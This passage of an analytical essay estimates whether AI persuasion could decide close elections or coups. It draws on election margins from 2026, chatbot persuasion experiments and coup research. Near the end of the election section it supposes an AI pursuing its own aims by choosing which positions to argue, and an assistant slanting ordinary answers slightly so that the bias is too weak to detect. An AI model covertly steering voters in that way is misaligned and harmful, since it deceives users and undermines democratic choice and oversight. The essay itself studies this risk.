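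If about fifty countries hold a competitive presidential election every five years, there were some 250 in the period the eleven cases cover, and the eleven are a little over 4% of them. If nearer a hundred countries do, the share is about 2%, the same as in the US House. Either way, a national election within one point is uncommon, though most people who follow politics will see several.

Brazil's runoff on 25 October belongs in neither group, but it shows that polls can forecast a close race when the result is not close. Datafolha's last poll, which interviewed 4,050 voters over the two days before the runoff, had Senator Flávio Bolsonaro ahead of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by 51% to 49%. A second firm had the same figures, and El Comercio's *¿Quién ganó las elecciones en Brasil 2026?* (2026) called both polls a technical tie. Bolsonaro had also led the first round by about 2.2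 million votes, and no first-round runner-up had ever won a Brazilian runoff. Jovem Pan's *A eleição de 2026 foi mais apertada que a de 2022?* (2026) reports that Lula won by 4,430,191 votes, or 3.58 points.

On the eve of the vote, both campaigns had good reason to pay a lot for help worth a point or two, but that help would not have changed the result.

### A close seat and a close struggle for power

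In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, a few seats were closer than the vote in Peru, though control of Congress was not close. In North Carolina's 5th district, Democrat Chuck Hubbard beat Virginia Foxx, the chair of the House Rules Committee, by 330 votes out of 287,000, as Associated Press' *Chuck Hubbard defeats Rep. Virginia Foxx after a recount* (2026) reported. In Minnesota's 1st district, Democrat Jake Johnson beat Brad Finstad by 317 votes out of about 325,000, after a full hand recount requested by Finstad cut Johnson's certified lead of 324 by seven votes.

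The table compares these two seats with the three presidential elections. The last column gives the smallest number of the winner's voters who could have reversed the result by switching to the loser.

| 2026 contest | Winner's lead in votes | Lead as a share of votes | Switches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, president | 49,641 | 0.27% | 24,821 (1 voter in 740) |
| Colombia, president | 251,854 | 0.97% | 125,928 (1 in 210) |
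| Brazil, president | 4,430,191 | 3.58% | 2,215,096 (1 in 56) |
| US House, North Carolina 5th | 330 | 0.11% | 166 (1 in 1,700) |
| US House, Minnesota 1st | 317 | 0.10% | 159 (1 in 2,000) |

If 325 people in the two House districts had changed their minds, two different people would be going to Congress, but little else would have changed. Democrats won 260 seats to the Republicans' 173, with two runoffs in Louisiana still to come, according to CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*. Republicans would have had to win 43 more of the Democrats' seats to keep them below the 218 needed for a majority. By the estimate above, help that moves every margin one point towards the same party changes about five of the 435 seats. Saving the Republican majority would have taken roughly eight or nine points everywhere, though a year with a large national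 swing may have its own pattern of margins. The Senate was not close either, as Democrats had at least 54 of its 100 seats before the last results came in.

In 2024, by contrast, Republicans won 220 House seats, so losing three would have cost them the majority. They won their three closest races, in Iowa, Colorado and Pennsylvania, by a combined total of about 7,300 votes. If about 3,700 Republican voters in those districts had voted for the Democrats instead, the Democrats would have won the House. Help that gained the Democrats about one point in every race would also have given them the House.

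A small advantage can change who controls a legislature only if the winning party's seat total is close to the majority line and it won enough of its seats narrowly. The second condition is easy to meet, since a chamber of several hundred members almost always has a few seats decided by a point or less. Seat totals close to the majority line are much less common, so anyone who judges by the number of close seats will greatly overestimate how often a little help could have changed the government.

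Close seats are also hard to pick out in advance. Finstad had won his district by nearly 17 points in 2024 (Los Angeles Times, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount*, 2026), and Foxx had beaten Hubbard by almost ten (Public Radio East, *Virginia Foxx concedes to Chuck Hubbard after recount*, 2026). Both seats looked safe on past results. Nobody had expected the Senate race in Mississippi to be competitive, but it was "razor-thin" in the first days of counting (CBS News, *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress*, 2026). A national swing against a party makes some of its marginal seats hopeless and some of its safe seats marginal. Late polls can show which seats have become close, though few firms poll a district that everybody thinks is safe. A candidate in a safe seat also has little reason to make concessions in return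 for help.

### The butterfly ballot

George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, which made him president instead of Al Gore. The election is a rare case in which researchers could show that one small cause had an effect larger than the margin.

Palm Beach County, which leaned heavily Democratic, used what became known as a butterfly ballot. It listed the candidates on two facing pages, with a single column of punch holes down the middle. Bush was first on the left-hand page and Gore second, but the second hole was for Pat Buchanan of the small Reform Party, whose name was at the top of the right-hand page, and the third was for Gore. A Gore supporter who read down the left-hand page and punched the second hole voted for Buchanan.

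Jonathan Wand and five colleagues, in *The Butterfly Did It* (2001), estimated that more than 2,000 Democratic voters in Palm Beach County voted for Buchanan by mistake. Of the 3,053 US counties where he was on the ballot, Palm Beach had the most anomalous excess of votes for him. Absentee voters there had a ballot without facing pages, and Buchanan's share of the election-day vote was four times his share among them. No other Florida county had a significant difference of this kind. His election-day votes also tended to come from Democratic precincts and from people who had chosen the Democrat for the Senate, unlike votes for other Reform candidates in the county.

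Each mistake took one vote from Gore and gave Bush none, so 2,000 mistakes moved the margin by nearly four times the 537 votes that separated the candidates. The estimate could be off by half and the ballot design would still have decided the election. This conclusion is so firm because absentee voters in the same county chose among the same candidates on a ballot without the butterfly design, so their votes are a fair guide to what would have happened without it. A campaign that reached a whole state with AI-written messages would leave no such comparison group unless someone had deliberately withheld the messages from some voters.

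The margin was so narrow that the ballot was only one of many decisive causes. Ralph Nader, who ran to Gore's left, won more than 97,000 votes in Florida. But no other cause has evidence this good, partly because the ballot's design was such an odd mistake and left such a clear trace in the count. Nobody planned it, and someone who wanted to take 2,000 votes from Gore would probably not have thought of page layout.

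The kind of help that matters changes once the votes are in, because campaigns no longer have to guess how many votes they need. Both sides know the gap almost exactly and can see which ballots are still in dispute. Geruso and Spears cite research suggesting that officials and judges may replace voters in settling a narrow election, for instance by ruling on half-punched ballots or on postal votes without the proper envelope. Florida officials rejected 21,973 absentee ballots in 2016, about forty times the margin of 2000, though this made no difference to the 2016 result. An AI that could check every tally sheet and draft a legal challenge overnight might be worth more to a losing candidate in the month after the vote than in the whole campaign.

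The losing side in a disputed election can also win concessions. In 1876 the Republican Rutherford Hayes led the Democrat Samuel Tilden by 185 electors to 184, amid credible allegations that fraud had given him South Carolina. Several states sent rival sets of electors, and Democrats in the Senate threatened to block the count. A few days before the inauguration, party leaders informally agreed that Hayes would become president and Republicans would end Reconstruction, the federal government's effort to remake the South after the Civil War. This left southern Democrats free to impose racial segregation.

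## How many votes can AI move?

A campaign that expects to fall a few thousand votes short could use AI to write advertisements, choose which doors to knock on or check tally sheets after the count. Researchers know most about another use, chatbots that try to change voters' minds. In their experiments, they decide at random which chatbot each person talks to, which gives them a comparison group that a real election lacks. If the groups think differently afterwards, the chatbot is almost certainly the reason.

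Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election (2,306 participants) and the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530) and Poland (2,118). People rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100, chose the issue that mattered most to them and wrote a few sentences about it. Some of the Americans chose a personal quality, such as integrity, instead of an issue. All participants then had a short conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue for one of the candidates, and rated their preference again.

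After these conversations, Americans who had talked to a pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Donald Trump than those who had talked to a pro-Harris one. The corresponding gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots in those two countries not to use facts and evidence, the gap fell by more than half.

Each gap compares two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so it measures the effect of switching the side an AI supports. No one in these experiments talked to a neutral chatbot, but if the two chatbots were about equally persuasive, each moved people by about half the gap, or 1.4 points in the United States and five in Canada and Poland.

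### Points are not votes

An average shift of three points on a 100-point scale can happen without anyone changing their vote, so it does not mean that 3% of people did. Suppose 100 Harris supporters are on a scale where 0 is strongly for Harris and 100 is strongly for Trump. If all of them move from 20 to 23, the average rises by three points and Harris loses no votes. If three of them move from 0 to 100 and the rest don't move, the average rises by the same amount and she loses three votes. The average also doesn't measure whether these people will vote.

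Lin and colleagues therefore asked participants whom they would vote for if the election were that day. Harris's share was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who talked to the pro-Trump one, and Trump's share was 2.2 points lower. The margin between the candidates therefore differed by 5.3 points between the two groups, or 2.6 points per chatbot if the effect is split evenly. Each person who switches sides moves the margin by two votes, so a campaign would gain 2.6 points if 1.3% of the people it talked to switched to its side. The table shows the same calculation for Canada, where Mark Carney faced Pierre Poilievre, and for the Polish runoff between Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki.

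| Experiment | Gap on the preference scale | Gap in each candidate's share of stated votes | One chatbot's effect on the margin | Same as this share switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 | 2.6 points | 1.3% |
| Canada | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 | 9.1 points | 4.6% |
| Poland, runoff | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 11.4, Nawrocki 13.3 | 12.3 points | 6.2% |

The last two columns are rough. They assume that the two chatbots were equally persuasive, and Lin and colleagues did not plan the American and Polish vote analyses in advance. The estimates are also imprecise, and the true gap in Harris's share could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.4 points. Above all, people answered minutes after the conversation, and nobody checked how they voted.

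The conversations also made some supporters more inclined to vote. Among Americans who were not already certain to vote, Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot rated their chance of voting 5.2 points higher than those who talked to a pro-Trump one. The equivalent gap for Trump supporters was 4.0 points. But at least half of the American participants had already put their chance at 100% before the conversations, which left little room for an increase. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found no overall effect on how likely people said they were to vote.

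### Opinions on policy move further

Chatbots have had larger effects on opinions about policy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The control group had no persuasive conversation, so the figures give the whole effect of one chatbot. The strongest model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people's agreement with a political statement by 11.8 points out of 100.

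An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, had an effect of 8.6 points. The difference must come from how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training on text, and it is twice the 1.6 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from ten times as much computing power. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points. Telling it to pack the conversation with facts raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, though the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

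The researchers also trained a second system to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop. A campaign therefore can't count on the biggest model to keep it ahead of its rival, and its net advantage may be small even if each chatbot's effect is large.

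Voters in a real election would also hear from human persuaders. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the question with one of four leading chatbots. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

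The chatbots also raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points. Chen and colleagues had meant to show an advertisement on this issue too, but a fault left the screen blank, so they estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a figure from an earlier experiment. The chatbots had far more time than the advertisements, and typically wrote over 600 words in a seven-turn conversation. On immigration, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 moved opinion by 22.4 points and xAI's Grok 4 by 18.8. If two campaigns used these models on the same voters, the one with Claude would be ahead by less than four points, compared with about twenty if only one campaign had a chatbot.

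Even skilled people are less persuasive than chatbots in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and gave them three weeks' notice, paid research time and cash bonuses. The debaters moved opinions on British policy questions by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary survey participants by 4.7. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and its lead over the other two groups was larger. Coaching from the same AI helped the debaters a little, but they were still less persuasive than it was.

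When Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for a debater, and could fit about 37 checkable claims into a conversation. Its advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver, accurate or not.

None of this carries over directly to a vote for president. People have usually heard much more about the candidates than about college fees for immigrants, which may be why Lin and colleagues found such a small effect in the American race. They also tested a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among 193 participants without a strong view, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for "yes" ended 22.7 points further towards "yes" than those whose chatbot argued for "no". That gap was nearly eight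 times the one in the presidential experiment. Referendums and races between little-known candidates are probably easier to sway than presidential races, although 193 people is a small sample.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, they had to go to another website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a non-political chat. In the first experiment, it also raised the share of a cash bonus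 that people gave to the organisation behind the petition by about 5 points.

Chatbots that changed more opinions did not reliably collect more petition signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, neither distinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for producing signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

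Fifteen combinations and eight strategies are few data points, and the eight strategies produced similar numbers of signatures, so a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed. The result means that ranking chatbots by how far they shift opinions may not predict which would win votes, though people's opinions may still affect what they do.

It isn't clear whether a vote is more like an opinion or a petition signature. Getting a supporter to the polls is similar to getting one to sign, though voting takes more effort. But someone who is going to vote anyway can switch candidates without any extra effort, so a change of preference may carry over to the ballot better than a change of opinion carries over to a petition.

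### How long the effect lasts

A campaign needs people to remain persuaded until they vote. In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Lin and colleagues surveyed their American participants again after more than a month, about a third of the change in candidate preference remained, as did half to two-thirds of the change in stated votes. Those figures would fall to a quarter and about 40% if the 16% who didn't reply had returned to their old views. When the researchers simply compared the two groups again, the only statistically clear difference was in the share who would vote for Harris.

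The effect shrinks further with time. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted everyone who had rated their opinions in the expert study, and 2,782 of them did so again, five to ten months after talking to an AI, a human persuader or a neutral chatbot. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Chatbot conversations in the spring would therefore have little effect on a November vote. A campaign would do better to hold them in the last few weeks, when voters are also hearing most from the other side.

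### An example: a margin of 22,000 votes

Suppose a country casts 10 million votes, and the losing candidate trails by 0.22 points, or 22,000 votes. If 11,000 of the winner's voters switch to the loser, the race is tied, and one more switch reverses the result. A campaign whose chatbot talks to 500,000 voters would need 2.2% of them to switch. The next table shows how many votes the margin would move if those 500,000 conversations had the effects on stated votes that Lin and colleagues found.

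| Effect taken from | Just after the conversations | If half of the effect lasts | If a third lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13,200 | 6,600 | 4,400 |
| Canada | 45,600 | 22,800 | 15,200 |
| Poland, runoff | 61,600 | 30,800 | 20,500 |

With the American effect, the campaign loses even if everybody votes the next morning. With the Canadian or Polish effect, it wins comfortably if people vote at once, still wins if half of the effect lasts, and loses if only a third lasts.

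Older experiments on real campaigns suggest that even the American figure may be too high. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 49 field experiments in which American campaigns tried to persuade voters through visits, phone calls, letters and advertisements. The best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. Effects appeared only in unusual cases, such as when a candidate held very unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters, or when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect soon afterwards.

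Campaigns have had more success in getting supporters to vote. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that in field experiments contact in person raises turnout more than other methods do, and that long, non-judgmental conversations with canvassers have durably shifted some entrenched attitudes. A chatbot might be more persuasive than the average canvasser because it knows more and never gets tired. But a switching rate of 2.2% is well above what American campaigns have usually managed in general elections, and the evidence that chatbots can exceed 2.2% comes from surveys.

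### Getting people to talk

The example assumes 500,000 conversations, and getting them may be the hardest part. A large national campaign could find enough staff. At 14 minutes each, the median in the comparison with expert persuaders, the conversations would take about 117,000 hours, or roughly a month's work for 700 people. The campaign would have much more trouble finding 500,000 voters who want to spend a quarter of an hour discussing politics with it, and AI does nothing to increase their number.

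The participants in these experiments had agreed to take a paid survey. Many became interested. In the 19-model study they could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but they averaged seven. A voter who gets an unexpected text from a campaign isn't paid to reply. If one in twenty agreed to a conversation, the campaign would have to contact all 10 million voters to reach its 500,000. It could instead send everyone a written argument. In the 19-model study a 200-word message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, but participants had to read it, whereas most people delete campaign messages.

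Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine that a campaign which disagreed with them on an issue they cared about wanted to talk to them. Interest in taking part averaged 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, and it made no measurable difference whether they would be talking to a person or a chatbot. But people found the chatbot less acceptable, were more inclined to avoid campaigns that used one, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. A campaign might therefore lose goodwill among many people who hear about its chatbot while persuading the few who talk to it. The study only measured reactions to a description, so we can't tell from it how many people would actually reply.

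A rival can also make voters wary of a chatbot by warning them that it is biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning, which included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other party, reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up the misconception altogether, compared with 22% after the strongest warning. People who read that warning also wrote longer replies and argued more.

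A 28% cut would reduce the 45,600 votes in the Canadian row of the table to about 33,000, which is still enough. The cut would matter more after some of the effect had worn off. A campaign may also get the reduced effect from the start, because Lin and colleagues had told their American participants that the chatbot was neutral. A campaign could not honestly say that, and if the law made it identify itself, voters would know whose side the chatbot was on. A label saying only that AI wrote the message is less of a problem, because research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite has not found that such labels make messages less persuasive.

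If both campaigns reached the same voters with equally good chatbots, their effects would roughly cancel out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides depend on the same few systems, the companies that build them could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. An AI with its own aims could do the same if it were able to make that choice.

### The 2026 midterms

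Campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on AI-made advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. About 8% of US adults used chatbots for information about the election. These figures don't measure how much AI helped campaigns.

Parties did not distribute the advertisements at random. They spend most in races they fear losing, so their spending correlates with defeat even if it works. Suppose a party buys AI-made advertisements in 20 races where it trails by three points and none in 20 races where it leads by three. If the advertisements are worth a full point, the party still loses the first 20 races and wins the other 20. Anyone comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that the advertisements had hurt the party.

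The size of the Democratic victory makes a small effect even harder to see. An extra point in every race would have saved Republicans about five House seats when they needed 43, and the swing varied between districts by far more than a point. The AI-made advertisements may have narrowed the Republican defeat or put voters off, and the results fit either explanation. To find out, a party would have to withhold such advertisements from some randomly chosen areas and compare the votes, but few campaign managers want to do that in an election they might lose.

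Unlike the chatbots in the experiments, these advertisements also did not converse with voters. AI's main contribution may have been to make the videos cheaper, leaving more money for airtime. The 8% who used chatbots did have conversations, but some may only have wanted to know where to vote. They also chose to use chatbots, so a difference between their votes and other people's could simply reflect their age or interest in politics.

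### Which margins are within reach

The change in the overall margin equals the share of voters reached multiplied by the effect on those voters. If a campaign talks to 5% of voters and shifts the margin among them by 2.6 points, the effect found in the American experiment, the overall margin shifts by 0.13 points. With the Canadian effect of 9.1 points, it shifts by 0.46. These are upper estimates because they apply only if people vote before the effect fades, the rival does nothing, and people who agree to talk to a campaign are as open to persuasion as people in a survey.

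A campaign with a good chatbot could therefore plausibly reverse a margin of around a tenth of a point today. At the American rate, 12,000 conversations would have erased Jake Johnson's 317-vote win in Minnesota, and about 20,000 would have been enough in Florida in 2000. Reversing Peru's 0.27-point margin would have required conversations with 10% of voters at the American rate, or 3% at the Canadian rate. Colombia's 0.97-point margin would have required 37% or 11%, which no campaign is likely to manage. A chatbot with the American effect would not have changed the result in Brazil even if it had talked to every voter.

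Wider reach would change this more than better arguments would. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. These chatbots don't need to invite people to a conversation. If 8% of voters in the country with 10 million votes consulted one, it would reach 800,000 people. The American effect would then move the margin by about 21,000 votes, just short of the 22,000 needed, and the Canadian effect would move it by 73,000. If 40% of voters used it, the American effect would move the margin by a full point, enough to reverse a result like Colombia's.

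An assistant that argued for one candidate as openly as the chatbots in these experiments would soon get caught, because anybody can ask it the same questions and publish the answers. A slight slant in ordinary answers would be harder to spot. It would probably change fewer minds per conversation, but people might have dozens of conversations before voting. If 40% of voters used the assistant, 11,000 switches would take only one user in about 360, roughly a fifth of the American rate. An experiment with 2,000 people would be far too small to detect an effect that weak.

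## Can a small advantage decide a coup?

A coup has no vote count to show how close it was, so researchers can only count how often each side wins. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227, or 49.7%, succeeded. It defines an attempt as an open and illegal move by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove a country's chief executive, and counts it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

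The 50% figure depends on which cases Powell and Thyne excluded. They checked 1,259 doubtful entries from 14 earlier lists and rejected more than 800, including 167 in which nobody had openly challenged the leader. Most of those were plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. The figure therefore covers only plotters who acted, not the many who gave up or whom the police arrested first. Mali's ruling officers arrested two generals and more than fifty soldiers after a reported coup attempt in August 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026), but the episode would count only if somebody had visibly moved against the government.

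Under the seven-day rule, a coup succeeds if the plotters remove the leader and survive for a week, which falls far short of ruling a country. The men who deposed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 count as failures because they lasted only three days, but the officers who took over Mauritania in 2005 count as successes, although they held elections and barred soldiers from standing.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, built their own list of coups with a ten-day rule and compared it with five others. The success rates ranged from 40% to 51%. The widest list, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, now has 1,161 events, including 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts. Its success rate is 54% without the other 281 events and 41% if they all count as failures.

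Coups have become much rarer. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. The success rate peaked around 1970 and 1980 and declined until about 2000, but 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. By October 2024 the Powell and Thyne list had grown to 491 attempts and 245 successes (49.9%), according to *coups and regimes*, a paper that uses the data. That is about 34 more attempts and 18 more successes than the list had up to 2010. Attempts therefore averaged about 2.5 a year after 2010, compared with 7.5 a year before, though corrections to older entries may explain part of the change. The totals may soon change again, because Powell and Thyne announced substantial revisions when they provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

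### Why a 50% success rate does not mean even odds

If half of all coups succeed, each one might be a toss-up, or half might be nearly certain to work and the other half nearly hopeless. A little help would often decide the outcome in the first case, but rarely in the second.

The table shows how this changes the value of help. Each row describes 100 coups, half of which would succeed without help. The help multiplies every plotter's odds of success by 1.5, which would raise a 50% chance to 60%.

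| The 100 coups | Successes without help | Successes with help |
|---|---|---|
| All have a 50% chance | 50 | 60 |
| Half have a 75% chance, half 25% | 50 | about 58 |
| Half have a 95% chance, half 5% | 50 | 52 |

The same help decides ten coups in the first row and two in the last, but the overall success rate is not enough to tell the rows apart.

Coups differ in their odds of success. Plotters in Venezuela failed in all 13 of their attempts, while plotters in Haiti succeeded in 9 of 13. If every coup were a coin toss, 13 in a row would fail about once in 8,000 tries. The plotters' position matters even more than the country. Albrecht and colleagues separate *elite officers*, such as defence ministers, service chiefs and members of a ruling junta, from *combat officers*, their term for soldiers of any rank outside the political elite. Between 1950 and 2017, elite officers succeeded in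 76.4% of their attempts and combat officers in 29%.

Those two figures resemble the middle row of the table, where help still decides a fair number of coups. The truth could be closer to the bottom row, because the odds surely vary within each group too.

The success rate may also reflect plotters' choices more than governments' strength. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. Failure can mean prison, exile or death, and sometimes punishment for the plotters' families, as *coups and regimes* points out, so few people will move on poor odds. If plotters wait until they have about an even chance, about half will succeed, however strong or weak their governments are. This fits the record since 1950, in which attempts became much rarer while the success rate stayed near one-half.

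AI help could therefore make coups far easier without changing the success rate. Plotters who would once have waited would move earlier, so there would be more attempts, but about half would still fail. Capozza's model is theoretical, and plotters do misjudge their chances, but it gives a good reason not to treat the 50% success rate as a measure of how evenly matched the two sides were.

### Officers join the side they expect to win

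Senior plotters may do better because other officers believe them. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on 300 hours of interviews and 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, treats a coup as a coordination problem. A colonel who learns that some army units have turned against the president could go to prison if he backs the loser, and there could be a civil war if the army splits evenly. So whether he likes the president or loathes him, he does best to join whichever side the other colonels will join, and each of them is trying to work out the same thing.

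Game theorists call this a *coordination game*. Singh uses a version in which a couple disagree about where to spend the evening but would both rather be together than apart. Officers who had lived through coups in Ghana mostly told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They thought about their own interests and their duty to their soldiers, whom they did not want to lose in a fight that was already decided. This helps explain why most coups involve little bloodshed. It also helps explain why plotters care so much about radio and television stations, since broadcasts matter because of what they lead officers to believe about one another.

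Singh sorts plotters into three groups: the top, usually generals; the middle, majors to colonels, who command the fighting units; and the bottom, captains down to privates. He found that coups are more likely to succeed when their ringleaders have higher rank. He thinks this is because generals, unlike captains, have the connections and standing to make a coup look like a settled matter.

A small signal can have a large effect in a coup. Suppose a country has ten garrison commanders, and each will join the plotters once he sees enough others on board. The first needs nobody, the second needs to see one, the third two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first commander moves, the second follows, then the third, until all ten have joined. But if the second commander is slightly more cautious and also needs to see two, nobody follows the first and the coup fails by nine to one.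 A false rumour that one more commander had joined would restart the chain, because the second and third would both believe that two had joined and come over, and the rest would follow.

The two versions differ only in how cautious one man is, yet the final line-up is lopsided in both, ten to none in one and one to nine in the other. A coup can therefore be as close as the 2000 presidential vote in Florida without producing a narrow margin to measure. Counting troops and putting the totals into a contest success function could also be misleading, because the plotters' strength depends on how strong other people think they are.

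The example is set up so that a small push decides the outcome. If several commanders had been ready to follow the first, the second man's doubts would have made no difference. If nobody had been willing to follow until five had moved, no plausible rumour would have helped. Coordination makes it possible for a small push to decide a coup, but nobody knows how often real armies are this finely balanced, because officers don't announce beforehand what would make them join.

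### Force and grievance as rival explanations

Singh argued against two older accounts of coups. Edward Luttwak's handbook treats a coup as a battle won by the faster, more secretive and more competent side. Others see it as a kind of violent election among powerful people, won by the side with the more popular cause. If the first account is right, AI help matters most when it adds to plotters' force or competence. The experiments on persuasion are relevant if the second is right, because AI help then matters most when it changes minds about the government.

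The statistics alone don't rule out either explanation. Sutton (2016), in a review that shares the book's title, *Seizing Power*, points out that Singh's quantitative case rests on two correlates of success, the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups. Higher rank might simply bring more hard power. One objection is that colonels, not generals, directly command the fighting units. Capozza also observes that the plotters with the least firepower have the highest success rate. In his model, a person's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and large numbers of supporters add nothing.

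Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, thinks plotters may get a hearing only because soldiers already consider the government illegitimate. She also questions Singh's example of a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. Singh thinks it nearly succeeded because the plotters' messages confused senior officers into doing nothing. But it collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters, so loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging.

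The historian Danny Orbach objects to Singh's sample. The list starts in 1950, which excludes the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan, and seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Orbach accepts the coordination theory as broadly useful but thinks ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allows.

### Tokyo, Moscow and Niamey

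One of Orbach's own cases is Tokyo in February 1936. Junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into the centre of the city, assassinated political and military leaders, and occupied large parts of it. On the first day the army's leadership seemed divided, the rebels' sympathisers were better placed than their opponents, and some undecided officers were considering joining them. Then Emperor Hirohito, who rarely intervened in government, ordered the army to put down the revolt and told his generals that he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if they did not act. The army turned against the rebels, and their soldiers deserted. Ending the revolt took three days only because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

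A few sentences from Emperor Hirohito changed the outcome, which fits the coordination account. But they worked because Japanese soldiers, including the rebels, regarded the emperor as divine. The same words from a cabinet minister would probably have achieved little. An AI could draft a better appeal than Hirohito's and still lack the divine status that made his effective.

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials attempted a coup with the support of the top of the armed forces. They had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. Yeltsin's side spread the message, much of it untrue, that the plotters were decrepit old men without support and that soldiers were deserting them in great numbers. The plotters lost confidence that their troops would obey, so they called off the attack on the parliament building at the last moment, and the coup collapsed shortly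 afterwards. Singh and Orbach both read this as a victory for the side that handled information better. The coup is the best evidence here that an advantage in information can beat an advantage in force, although the plotters' cause was already failing.

The mutiny in Niger on 29 August 2026 suggests the opposite. Its target was General Abdourahamane Tiani, who had taken power in a coup in July 2023. Shooting began at about one in the morning around an air base beside the airport of Niamey, the capital, and spread to the area around the presidential palace. State television went off the air for just over an hour. Around midday the soldiers holding the base released an anonymous recording in which they claimed to have dissolved the country's institutions, according to Xibaaru's *La mutinerie à Niamey prend fin après une journée de combats* (2026), which relays reports by the French broadcaster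 RFI. By early evening some had surrendered after talks, and Tiani's presidential guard had retaken the base from the others.

It is disputed whether the event was even a coup attempt. According to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026), state media spoke of "hundreds of disaffected soldiers". The government avoided calling it a coup attempt. New Vision's *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion* (2026) says that the mutineers never made a public statement and leaves open what they wanted.

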